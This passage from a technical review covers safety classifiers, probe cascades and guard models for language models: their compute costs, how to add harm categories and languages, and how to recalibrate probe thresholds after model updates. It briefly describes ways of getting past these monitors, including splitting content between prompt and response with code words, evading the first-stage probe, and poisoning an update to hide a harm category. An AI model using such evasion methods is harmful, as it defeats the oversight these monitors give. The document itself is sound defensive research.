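The balance between a retrained layer and a probe changes when the second stage uses more compute. In the 2025 experiments, Cunningham and colleagues used a fully trained version of the largest model as the second stage, so C₂ was 100%. A retrained layer then had to lower escalation by only about 4 points to offset its own compute, and it generally gave the best accuracy for the compute used. When total compute had to stay below 5%, the moving-average probe did best, because a retrained layer would have used 4.25 points of that budget and left room to escalate less than 1% of inputs, while the probe could escalate almost 5%. Both reduced compute more than tenfold without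 a significant loss of performance on the fixed test set.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's production design came out of a series of changes, and Cunningham and colleagues report the cost of each version:

| Version | Computation, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
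| Two fine-tuned classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a fine-tuned classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The team moved to a single classifier for the whole exchange because attackers had learned to split harmful content between the prompt and the response. Some told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless on its own. Checking the two together exposed the code words, but it took 50% more compute because a larger model also had to process the responses.

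In the final system, the probe screens every exchange using the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These already depend on the prompt, so the probe gets the context at no extra cost. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores and decides on the result:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

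For example, if the probe score is +2 and the classifier score is −1, the combined score is +0.65, so a high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that leans slightly towards safe. Many cascades instead discard the first score once the second is available.

The advertised 40-fold saving is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any version in the table. Relative to the separate classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Only part of the saving comes from the probe. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software gave a threefold saving on their own, and adding a small fine-tuned first stage raised that to 5.4-fold.

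The rest of the saving came from replacing that first stage with a probe, and the cascade formula accounts for it well. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's compute. A probe that uses negligible compute and escalates 5.5% brings the total to 0.055, which is consistent with the eightfold reduction the team reports. On stored jailbreak attempts and related exchanges, a similar system matched the larger classifier with a hundredth of its compute. By the same formula, the 5.5% rate in live traffic implies about 18 times less compute than running that classifier on everything.

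Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system would add roughly 1% total overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The team measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system in the background on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The rate is well below the 0.38% published for the first generation, but the team's own version of that older design refused only 0.073%. The two versions that needed more compute refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes all refusals, some of which may have been correct.

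### Gemini's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to a prompted Gemini model, whose classification then replaces the probe's. The probe can therefore flag a prompt without a second model checking it, which Anthropic's probe cannot do.

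The selected probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. If the prompts escalated to Flash cost as much as average ones, only about 2% of prompts were escalated. The study also highlights a setting that escalates 8%, which by the same calculation would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone. Escalating more prompts reduced the error up to a point, after which it rose again.

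Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens. The two-stage system clearly costs less than Flash alone, but its accuracy advantage is less certain because the error bars of most settings overlap and the team used test results to compare thresholds.

### Why different errors help

A cascade, in which a weaker classifier decides which requests a stronger one checks, can be more accurate than the stronger classifier alone. Suppose the stronger classifier alone catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones. A probe in front of it escalates 99% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 0.99 × 90% = 89.1% of harmful requests and flags 0.05 × 1% = 0.05% of benign ones. The operator can then lower the stronger classifier's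 threshold until the cascade's false-positive rate is back at 1%, and will usually catch more than 90% of harmful requests.

A cascade reduces false positives only if the two classifiers make at least some different mistakes. If the probe also flags every benign request that the stronger classifier wrongly flags, the false-positive rate stays at 1% and the cascade only loses some true positives. Cunningham and colleagues found that some of their cascades slightly outperformed the strongest model alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors.

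Averaging scores, as in Constitutional Classifiers++, has a similar benefit. If two scores have random errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has the variance:

σ² (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging reduces the typical error by less than 3% at a correlation of 0.9 and by 13% at 0.5. This helps explain why combining the Haiku classifier with the probe worked better than combining it with another fine-tuned classifier, since the probe's scores correlated less with Haiku's.

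The probe and the Haiku classifier were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe uses the protected model's own hidden states, while the classifier processes the text again with another network. Anthropic also argues, plausibly, that hidden states are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output, but the red-teaming tested only the combined system. A cascade also gives attackers a new target, because an attack that reliably evades the probe never reaches the stronger classifier.

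### Who can reuse the hidden states

Anthropic and Google run the models they protect, so they can add a probe that reuses the models' hidden states and needs very little extra computation. Their API customers usually don't have access to those hidden states. Companies that host an open-weight chatbot can reuse its computation in the same way if their serving software exposes the hidden states.

Running a separate backbone can work well even when another model produced the text. OpenAgentSafety contains trajectories from five other agents, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and TACIT's probe beat the best guard on that benchmark by more than 24 points of macro-F1. Much of that lead came from training on the same benchmark. When Jiao and Anderson left it out of training, the probe's multi-layer version led by 8 points on Qwen and 11 on Llama.

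Without shared hidden states, a head's usefulness as a first stage depends on the size of its backbone. A cascade costs less than its second stage alone only if the fraction of inputs escalated, f, is below 1 − C₁/C₂. A head on a separate 8-billion-parameter model costs about as much to run as an 8-billion-parameter guard with a short verdict, so adding the head as a first stage nearly always increases the total cost. With a 300-million-parameter embedding model, C₁ is about 4% of C₂, and at 5% escalation the cascade costs about 9% as much as running the guard on every input.

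## Adding a new harm category or language

Operators often have to cover a harm outside their classifier's categories, such as a new kind of scam. They can train another head on vectors they already store, fine-tune the guard model again, or add a rule to the policy text in the guard's prompt.

| | New head | Fine-tuning the guard again | Rewriting the policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for training | Tens to thousands for the new category | New examples plus a sample of the old categories | None |
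| Computation | Seconds to minutes | Often hours on a GPU | No training, but a longer prompt on every check |
| Effect on existing categories | None if the heads are independent | Any verdict can change | Any verdict can change |
| What to re-test | The new category and the overall false-positive rate | Every category | Every category |

All three need labelled examples for testing, including the policy rewrite.

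Adding an independent head doesn't change the other heads' scores, but it adds false alarms if the service blocks everything that any head flags. A hundred heads that each flag a different 0.1% of benign traffic would together flag 10% of it. LionGuard 2's heads, however, share two trained layers, and retraining those layers for a new category can change every score.

Fine-tuning changes weights that all the categories depend on. As an earlier example showed, one narrow round of fine-tuning can make a guard flag many more safe prompts. Fine-tuning also takes far longer than training heads. In a pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, Tan and colleagues trained heads on OpenAI embeddings in 60 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA took 16 hours on an A100 GPU. The heads scored slightly higher than the guard on the team's own test set (an F1 of 82.9 compared with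 82.1) but four points lower on the Singlish part of RabakBench (85.8 compared with 89.8).

### How few labels a head needs

*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, December 2024) reports that a classifier head can need very few training examples. Its method, LEC, trains a linear classifier on the hidden state of each layer in turn and keeps the best layer. With a middle layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B, five training examples gave an F1 of 82, above Llama Guard 3 1B (65) and 8B (71). Fifteen examples gave 87, above GPT-4o's 82. Other backbones needed somewhat more examples, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the head on Llama Guard 3 8B needed 15 or 55 to pass GPT-4o.

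These counts are weak evidence of how many labels a new category needs today. All the unsafe texts came from SALAD, a collection of harmful questions, and all the safe ones came from real chatbot conversations. The Legilimens test had the same weakness. Sawtell and colleagues also did not train the guards or GPT-4o on this data.

The test with 66 categories is even weaker evidence of how well a classifier names harms. With 35 examples, the small Qwen head scored 45 against GPT-4o's 44, but 35 examples can't cover 66 categories. Half of the test texts were safe, and the score weights each category by its size, so a classifier that separated safe from unsafe perfectly but got every harm category wrong would score 50.

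*Signals and Queries* (Marcovitz, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison from outside safety. It tested ways to detect which of 36 airline policies apply at each point in a customer-service conversation. For each policy, a language model wrote 10 messages that should trigger it and 10 near misses. Marcovitz trained a logistic regression on embeddings from a small frozen encoder, then fine-tuned the same encoder contrastively, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. With thresholds chosen for at least 90% recall, the frozen version had 91% recall and 32% precision, and the fine-tuned version had 90% recall and 31% precision. Twenty examples per policy were apparently too few for fine-tuning to improve on the frozen embeddings.

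Better examples helped much more than fine-tuning. When Marcovitz replaced the generated messages with ones from the benchmark's own conversations, precision at 90% recall rose from 33.9% to 43.5% with one of the embedding models. The new positives accounted for only 0.5 points of the gain, and the new near misses for the rest. Tripling the number of generated near misses had made no difference, because most of the extra ones resembled those already in the set. Someone with a small labelling budget should therefore probably spend much of it on benign texts from real traffic that look like the new harm. The exact gains are uncertain because a language model assigned the labels, Marcovitz did not measure its agreement with people, and the held-out half had only 131 conversation states.

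*PolicyMem* (2026) directly tests adding held-out safety categories. Its system stores policies in a memory, and a developer adds a policy by inserting an entry. With the Aegis 2.0 policies inserted but no labelled Aegis examples, detection reached 92% of the jointly trained level. Naming the violated policy was much harder, with a mean average precision of 0.271 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fifty examples per policy raised that score to 93% of the jointly trained level. Detection probably worked well without labels because Aegis overlaps with the training data, covering familiar harms such as violence and hate speech. A harm unlike anything in training would be a harder test.

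### SingGuard-NSFA: a written verdict and heads on one backbone

*SingGuard-NSFA* describes a guard from Ant Group that offers both a generated verdict and separate classifier heads. It covers threats to AI agents, such as prompt injection and credential theft, and comes in four sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

The team first fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to write an analysis followed by a list of risks. It then froze the models and trained one small network per risk domain on the last token's vector, with five for user requests and two for agent responses. These networks take 45 to 57 milliseconds per text and can screen all traffic. The written analysis takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds and is meant for reviewing flagged cases.

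At the largest model size, the written verdict and the classifier heads detect threats almost equally well. On the team's benchmark of user requests, the F1 scores are 96.95 for the written verdict and 96.36 for the heads. On requests adapted from five public datasets, they are 91.29 and 91.23. The heads are worse at identifying the risk domain, with a macro-F1 across domains of 87.4 compared with 91.5, mainly because they assign too many domains to the same text.

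To test whether the backbone could support a new category, the team trained a head for ordinary content safety, which the backbone's fine-tuning had left out. The head scored 86.5 on prompts and 87.1 on responses, within a point of the best model in each comparison. Its training data came from the same study as the test sets, so it had the advantage in labelling policy described earlier.

Adding the team's agent-security heads to a frozen Llama Guard 3 raised its F1 on user requests from 67.7 to 85.2 and its recall from 52.5% to 94.1%. Those figures imply that precision fell from 95% to about 78%, and that the share of benign requests flagged rose from about 2% to 23%. Many of these benign requests were deliberately made to resemble harmful ones, but the increase is still large. By the same calculation, heads trained on the same data flag only about 5% of benign requests on the 9-billion-parameter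 SingGuard backbone. The base models differ, but the gap suggests that a new head works much better on a backbone whose earlier training covered related risks.

The number of heads hardly matters for speed. Going from 5 to 50,000 heads on the smallest model added only 9 milliseconds. As heads are added, false alarms would become a problem long before speed did. The inclusionAI model card *SingGuard-NSFA-4B-GGUF* recommends tuning each domain's threshold to the service's own traffic.

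### Guards that take a written policy

A guard with a policy in its prompt can cover a new category without examples as soon as someone writes the rule, which no classifier head can do. An operator can also use such a guard to label candidate texts for a future head, much as language models labelled the training data for LionGuard 2.

How closely these guards follow an unfamiliar policy is another matter. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight guard for custom policies, on 1,000 conversations. Each conversation came with three policies. The first had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. The third had a similar structure but used invented concepts, so a model could not fall back on what it already knew about safety. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model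 identified exactly the set of violated rules:

| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6 | 46.5 | 54.0 |
| With exceptions and conditions | 2.0 | 42.3 | 35.3 |
| With invented concepts | 0.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |

The measure is strict because a mistake on any one rule fails the whole case. If errors on different rules were independent, getting 46.5% of 16-rule cases exactly right would take about 95% accuracy per rule. Language models chose the labels by majority vote, and experts agreed with just over 90% of the labels in a sample, so some answers counted as errors may be correct.

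Even so, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a serious problem for anyone who keeps adding clauses to a long policy. Checking one rule at a time avoids most of the drop, partly because the benchmark supplies each rule with its relevant context. This takes one call per rule, or about 29 calls for a policy of the second kind. An operator adding one category could put that rule and its exceptions in a separate call, which would also leave the existing prompt and its verdicts unchanged.

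*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested more directly whether verdicts depend on the rules. For texts that violated a policy, the researchers deleted only the violated rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard fine-tuned to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should have no effect, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

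Li and colleagues built Latent Policy Guard to correct this, pairing each training example with a different list of rules. But in Sadhu and colleagues' test, described earlier, the model rarely changed its verdict when the rules changed, so training on varied rule lists evidently wasn't enough. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses more targeted training data, which keeps an agent's behaviour fixed and edits a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy, so that the guard trains on the policy differences the others miss. After a rule change, any guard needs to be tested on pairs of policies that should give opposite verdicts on the same text.

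### Adding a language

A head trained on English can work in another language if the backbone gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. Layers differ in how far they do this. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measure it with a score for each layer:

U = mean of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − mean of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) over all i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the vector of an English sentence, lᵢ is the vector of its translation, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The second term subtracts the similarity of unrelated sentences. If translations have a similarity of 0.95 at one layer and unrelated pairs have 0.90, that layer scores only 0.05 because it gives nearly all sentences similar vectors. A layer where translations have 0.70 and unrelated pairs have 0.30 scores 0.40.

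In Llama 3.3 70B, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. A small network on that layer averaged 73.4% accuracy on four toxicity datasets, compared with 59.1% for the last layer and 68.3% for layer 75. Choosing a layer by this score requires translated sentences but no harm labels, which is useful for a language without such labels.

Verma and colleagues trained the classifier on translations of 2,800 English examples, using about half of their 73 languages, 20 of which were ciphers such as base64. The classifier averaged 86.4% accuracy on six multilingual benchmarks, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, a guard fine-tuned on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. On languages it wasn't trained on, the classifier averaged 81.9%, while a PolyGuard fine-tuned on the classifier's training languages averaged 75.1%.

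OmniGuard's average lead over PolyGuard comes almost entirely from test sets that seem to contain only harmful prompts, since a guard that flags almost nothing scores near 0% on them and 39% to 50% on the others. On an all-harmful set, a lower threshold for flagging always helps. On the four sets that include benign texts, PolyGuard scores 1.5 to 3 points higher than OmniGuard. OmniGuard therefore looks roughly as good as a much more heavily trained guard, which is impressive for so small a classifier, but the averages don't show that it is better.

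Performance depends on how well the backbone represents the language. OmniGuard averaged 86.2% on natural languages and 73.1% on ciphers. Its accuracy at detecting harmful requests written as Python code rose from about 50% to nearly 100% with fewer than five examples. However, the harmful and benign texts in that test came from different datasets, so the result has the same weakness as LEC's.

LionGuard 2's training set contained no machine-translated text, and Chinese, Malay and Tamil appeared only as words mixed into Singlish, yet the head did well on Chinese and Malay. On the Tamil part of RabakBench, a head trained on Singlish alone had an F1 of 50.9. When Tan and colleagues added Malay and Tamil translations of the same comments, the F1 fell to 23.1. The final mix of Singlish and English reached 66.5 without any translations.

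OmniGuard's success with machine translation does not necessarily contradict the finding from Tan's team. After checking samples, the team suspected that its translation model had lost the toxicity of the comments, many of which were full of slang. If so, the labels no longer matched the texts. Native speakers should check a sample of translated harmful texts before they are used to train a head, and the test set should include text that people originally wrote in the target language.

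The Singapore results also show that closer alignment between languages doesn't always mean better classification. OpenAI's embedding model gave English sentences and their Malay or Tamil translations less similar vectors than two rival models did, but heads trained on it performed best. This comparison doesn't test OmniGuard's score, because it used plain similarity without subtracting the similarity of unrelated sentences. Still, it suggests choosing between embedding models by training a head on each.

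### A worked example with 50 positives

Suppose an operator wants to catch requests for help forging medical prescriptions. The operator has 50 labelled examples, existing heads for other harms, and stored embeddings of 20,000 ordinary requests that no head has trained on.

1. The operator collects 150 negatives in the proportions that the SingGuard team used: 50 near misses, such as "How long is a prescription valid?", 50 harmful requests from other categories and 50 ordinary requests. The last two groups already have stored vectors, so only 100 texts need to go through the backbone.
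2. It divides the 200 texts into five parts, keeping rewordings of the same request together. It trains five logistic regressions, each on four parts, and uses each to score the fifth. The penalty λ comes from an existing head, because choosing it on the held-out texts would inflate the result.
3. For each of the five heads, it finds the threshold that flags 20 of the 20,000 ordinary requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A person checks those 20, since some may be real forgery requests.
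4. It counts how many of the 50 positives score above the threshold of the head that did not train on them.
5. It trains the final head on all 200 texts and sets its threshold in the same way.

If 40 of the 50 positives pass, the measured recall is 80%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true recall:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of positives, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The same 80% means very different things at different sample sizes:

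| Positives tested | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% |

A separate test set of 10 positives would therefore provide almost no information about recall, so the example scores all 50 through cross-validation. Even a classifier that catches all 50 could have a true recall of 93%. The interval is also valid only if the examples are independent and resemble future requests. If the 50 positives are really 10 requests in five wordings each, the interval in the first row is more accurate.

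With only 20 flags, the true false-positive rate is also uncertain and could plausibly be from 0.06% to 0.15%. If one request in 10,000 concerns forgery, a million requests would produce about 80 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. The new head should therefore start by sending flagged texts to a reviewer or a second classifier instead of blocking users. The reviewer's decisions provide more labels. Because flagged texts include only the forgery requests that the head already catches, the reviewer should also label a sample of requests that score just below the threshold.

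## Keeping the classifier working when the model beneath it changes

A classifier head is trained on one backbone's vectors. When an operator fine-tunes or replaces that backbone, the same text produces different vectors, so the head's scores change even though its weights stay the same. The head visibly stops running if the new vectors have a different length, but otherwise it keeps returning plausible scores with no sign of an error.

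A separate guard model takes text as input, so a chatbot update doesn't change the guard's verdict on a given text. The same is true of a head on a separate backbone, as long as the operator keeps that backbone fixed. Model changes mostly affect heads that reuse a chatbot's hidden states and heads on an embedding service whose provider may change the model.

### Sixteen updates with a fixed threshold

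In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured what happens to a probe's threshold in 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model with 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model's hidden states. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 main cases.

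They say that a threshold "fails closed" if the false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if it falls to half or less. Some of the results are:

| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harm caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 times | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
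| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 1 | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 times | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 2 | 5.9 times | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01. A service with a million benign requests would go from flagging about 10,000 of them to flagging about 150,000. In the last row, the probe began missing most of the harmful prompts. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases.

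The threshold failed closed in 8 of the 9 cases in the study's first phase and held in the other. In the second phase, it failed closed in 2 of 9 cases and open in 1. The phases differ in several ways, so the lower failure count doesn't show that later updates are safer. Every first-phase update starts from a base model, and most turn it into a chat model. The second phase mostly covers new versions of chat models and later training steps. The first phase also used raw prompts and averaged over all tokens, while the second put prompts into each chat model's template and averaged over the user's message alone. Shire and Kim chose only the second set of updates by a rule written in advance.

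The counts also depend on details of the method. Four of the failures are close enough to the twofold cut-off that a different split of the benign prompts could reverse them. When Shire and Kim used the last token's vector in the second phase and chose the layers again, three updates changed category, and two of them now failed open. The study shows that a threshold can shift a long way in either direction, but it doesn't show how often operators should expect this.

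### Why AUROC stays the same

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every benign score by 1, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 9%. If harmful scores also rise by 1, the ranking of texts stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

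The same happens if the update stretches all the scores. With harmful scores centred on 3 and the same standard deviation, the results are:

| Change to all scores | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Multiplied by 1.3 | 3.7% | 89% | 0.98 |

The third row is close to what happened between the two versions of Mistral Instruct. More generally, Shire and Kim rescaled the old benign scores to the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then calculated the flag rate. In the second phase, this method predicted the real change within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests on various layers, compared with 73.0% when using only the shift in the mean. In the 22 tests where the flag rate had clearly changed, the full method was that accurate 77.3% of the time.

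The kind of training matters too. In a controlled test, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps, the worst layer's false-positive rate was 1.6 times the target with general instructions and 21 times the target with one of the safety datasets. Longer training did not make the damage worse. They suspect that safety training moves benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Each result comes from a single training run.

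### Resetting the threshold

To repair the classifier, the operator runs stored benign prompts through the new model, scores them with the old head, and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The repair needs no new labels or retraining. In all nine first-phase cases, it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

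That average covers many random splits, and a single reset is much less exact. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign samples needed to estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Estimating a 1% target rate with a relative error of ±50% takes 1,600 samples, ±25% takes 6,400, and ±10% takes 40,000. If the threshold is reset using 1,000 prompts, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. A 0.1% target needs ten times as many samples for the same relative error.

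Resetting the threshold also doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the reset, the Mistral probe in the first row of the earlier table caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts must resemble the service's benign traffic, or the threshold won't suit that traffic.

The reference prompts used to reset the threshold must also be free of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a reference set of 1,000. Those ten received the highest scores, which pushed the new threshold above every benign prompt's score, and the probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Using unchecked live traffic instead carries a similar risk, even without an attacker. With one method that matches the old and new distributions of traffic scores, a rise in harmful requests from 1% to 5% cut detection to between 20.5% and 32.0%.

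Benign prompts can't reveal every kind of damage either. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs without triggering checks on AUROC or the estimated false-positive rate. A test with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category did detect it, though they designed that test after seeing the attack.

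### When the ranking gets worse

Sometimes an update mixes harmful and benign scores together so that no threshold can separate them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found this much more often than Shire and Kim did. Duan trained probes for four tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them after 12 kinds of update, at six layers and with five seeds, for 2,520 results.

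| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The frequency of large drops depended as much on the task as on the update. They occurred in 57% of results for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful prompts, and 8% for probes that separate XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones.

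The median AUROC loss under LoRA was 0.037 in Duan's experiments and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. It is unclear why the losses differ so much, but the choice of layer probably explains part of the gap. Duan pooled results from six layers, while Shire and Kim's figure is for their best layer. At other layers in Shire and Kim's data, AUROC fell by up to 0.106. The studies also used different models, data and amounts of training, and Duan used the last token's vector, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over tokens.

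The information a probe needs usually survives such an update. Across 42 of Duan's tests, retraining the probe on the new hidden states recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested realignment, a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies that map before the old probe. Realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by a fairly lenient standard (recovering half of the lost AUROC, or getting back above 0.70).

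Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold, however. When Shire and Kim tried it with one common kind of map, the false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, this happened in 13 of 27. Operators should therefore reset a probe's threshold after realigning it.

### Moving a probe to another model

Probes trained on a base model often still work on models derived from it. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to chat versions and to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training the same base models on another model's written reasoning. Although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, partly because movement at right angles to a probe's weights doesn't affect its score.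 The thresholds transferred less well. On the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's difficult benign prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models.

Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, since the vectors can differ in length and their entries have no common meaning. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives a theoretical reason why it can still work. Under mild conditions, two models with final vectors of the same length that always give the same output scores must have final hidden states related by an invertible matrix M and a constant c. If x = My + c, where x is the old state and y the new one, then:

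w·x + b = (Mᵀw)·y + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is also a linear probe, so every linear probe on one model has an exact counterpart on the other. In practice the match is only approximate, because real models differ in their outputs and most probes use earlier layers.

The study moved 11 probes from Qwen2.5 7B to Mistral 7B by running unlabelled texts through both models and aligning only the directions that the probes use. AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.976 on Qwen to 0.926 on Mistral, while AUROC for jailbreaks fell much further, from 0.974 to 0.669. The method also measures how much of a new probe's direction the existing probes cover, and gives a warning when coverage is low. A probe with low coverage can still transfer well, since a privacy probe with only 1.4% coverage reached 0.929 on Mistral when the study aligned the full hidden states.

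Another approach describes each text by its distance from a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, join a model's hidden states from all layers into one vector g and compute, for each anchor aᵢ:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

With 600 anchors, every model produces 600 numbers with the same meaning, whatever the size of its hidden states. Switching to a new model requires only one pass over the anchors, which don't need labels.

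Bakker and Louizos trained such probes to predict Llama Guard 3's verdict on a model's own answers. Among six models, AUROC on BeaverTails prompts was 0.949 when a probe was used on the model it was trained on and 0.864 when it was transferred to another. On ToxicChat the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. Results on newer models from other families were less consistent. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, transferred probes scored only 0.575 on BeaverTails and 0.669 on ToxicChat, though the BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because few of the newer models' answers to those prompts were unsafe. Transfer also reduced recall at a 10% false-positive rate more than it reduced AUROC.

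Retraining is quick and usually the better choice for an operator who still has the labelled texts. Even in Tsatsos's favourable cases, probes trained on the new model scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher in AUROC than transferred probes. Transfer is more useful when the labels are missing or can't be shared.

### A maintenance routine

For a head on a chatbot's hidden states, the operator should keep the original labelled texts, since stored vectors are useless once the model changes. It also needs several thousand checked benign prompts that outsiders can't edit, and 50 to 100 secret harmful prompts per category. Before each new model goes live:

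1. Run both sets through the new model, using the live chat template, and measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold.
2. Reset the threshold if that rate is off by more than sampling error.
3. Compare the share of harm caught in each category, at the new threshold, with the figure from before the update.
4. If any category has dropped clearly, retrain the head and choose its layer again. Without labelled texts, realign the hidden states instead.
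5. After retraining or realigning, set the threshold again and repeat the check on harmful prompts.

Any fine-tuning, however small, should trigger the full routine. If the model is only quantized, Duan's results suggest that a quick check of the first three steps is enough.

An operator whose head runs on a separate backbone should fix the model version and change it only on purpose. If the backbone is an embedding service, the operator can check for unannounced changes by sending the same few texts every day and comparing the vectors with stored ones. When the provider retires the model, the operator has to embed the labelled texts again with a replacement and train a new head.

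A guard model needs no reset when the chatbot changes, but the operator should still check it on a sample of the new chatbot's responses, which may be written differently. Replacing the guard takes more work. The new version may define harm differently. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparison because the categories had changed. If the guard outputs a score, the operator also has to reset its threshold using benign prompts. Berlin suggests converting each release's raw scores to a fixed scale, where 0.3 might always mean a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 a 0.1% rate, so that the rest of the software can keep its thresholds. In a test on credit-card fraud, this kept the false-positive rate within a relative 2.3% of its target, for targets from 0.1% to 10%. If the guard returns only a written verdict, the operator must measure the false-positive rate before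 switching and keep the old version if the new one flags too many benign prompts.

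## What the results say about where safety information lies in a model

A hidden state can't hold more information about harm than the prompt or response it comes from, because the backbone computes it from that text alone. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to extract from the hidden state, but the words alone may have made the answer obvious.

### Usable information

In information theory, this limit is the data-processing inequality. If X is the text, Y is the label and t is any computation, then:

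I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

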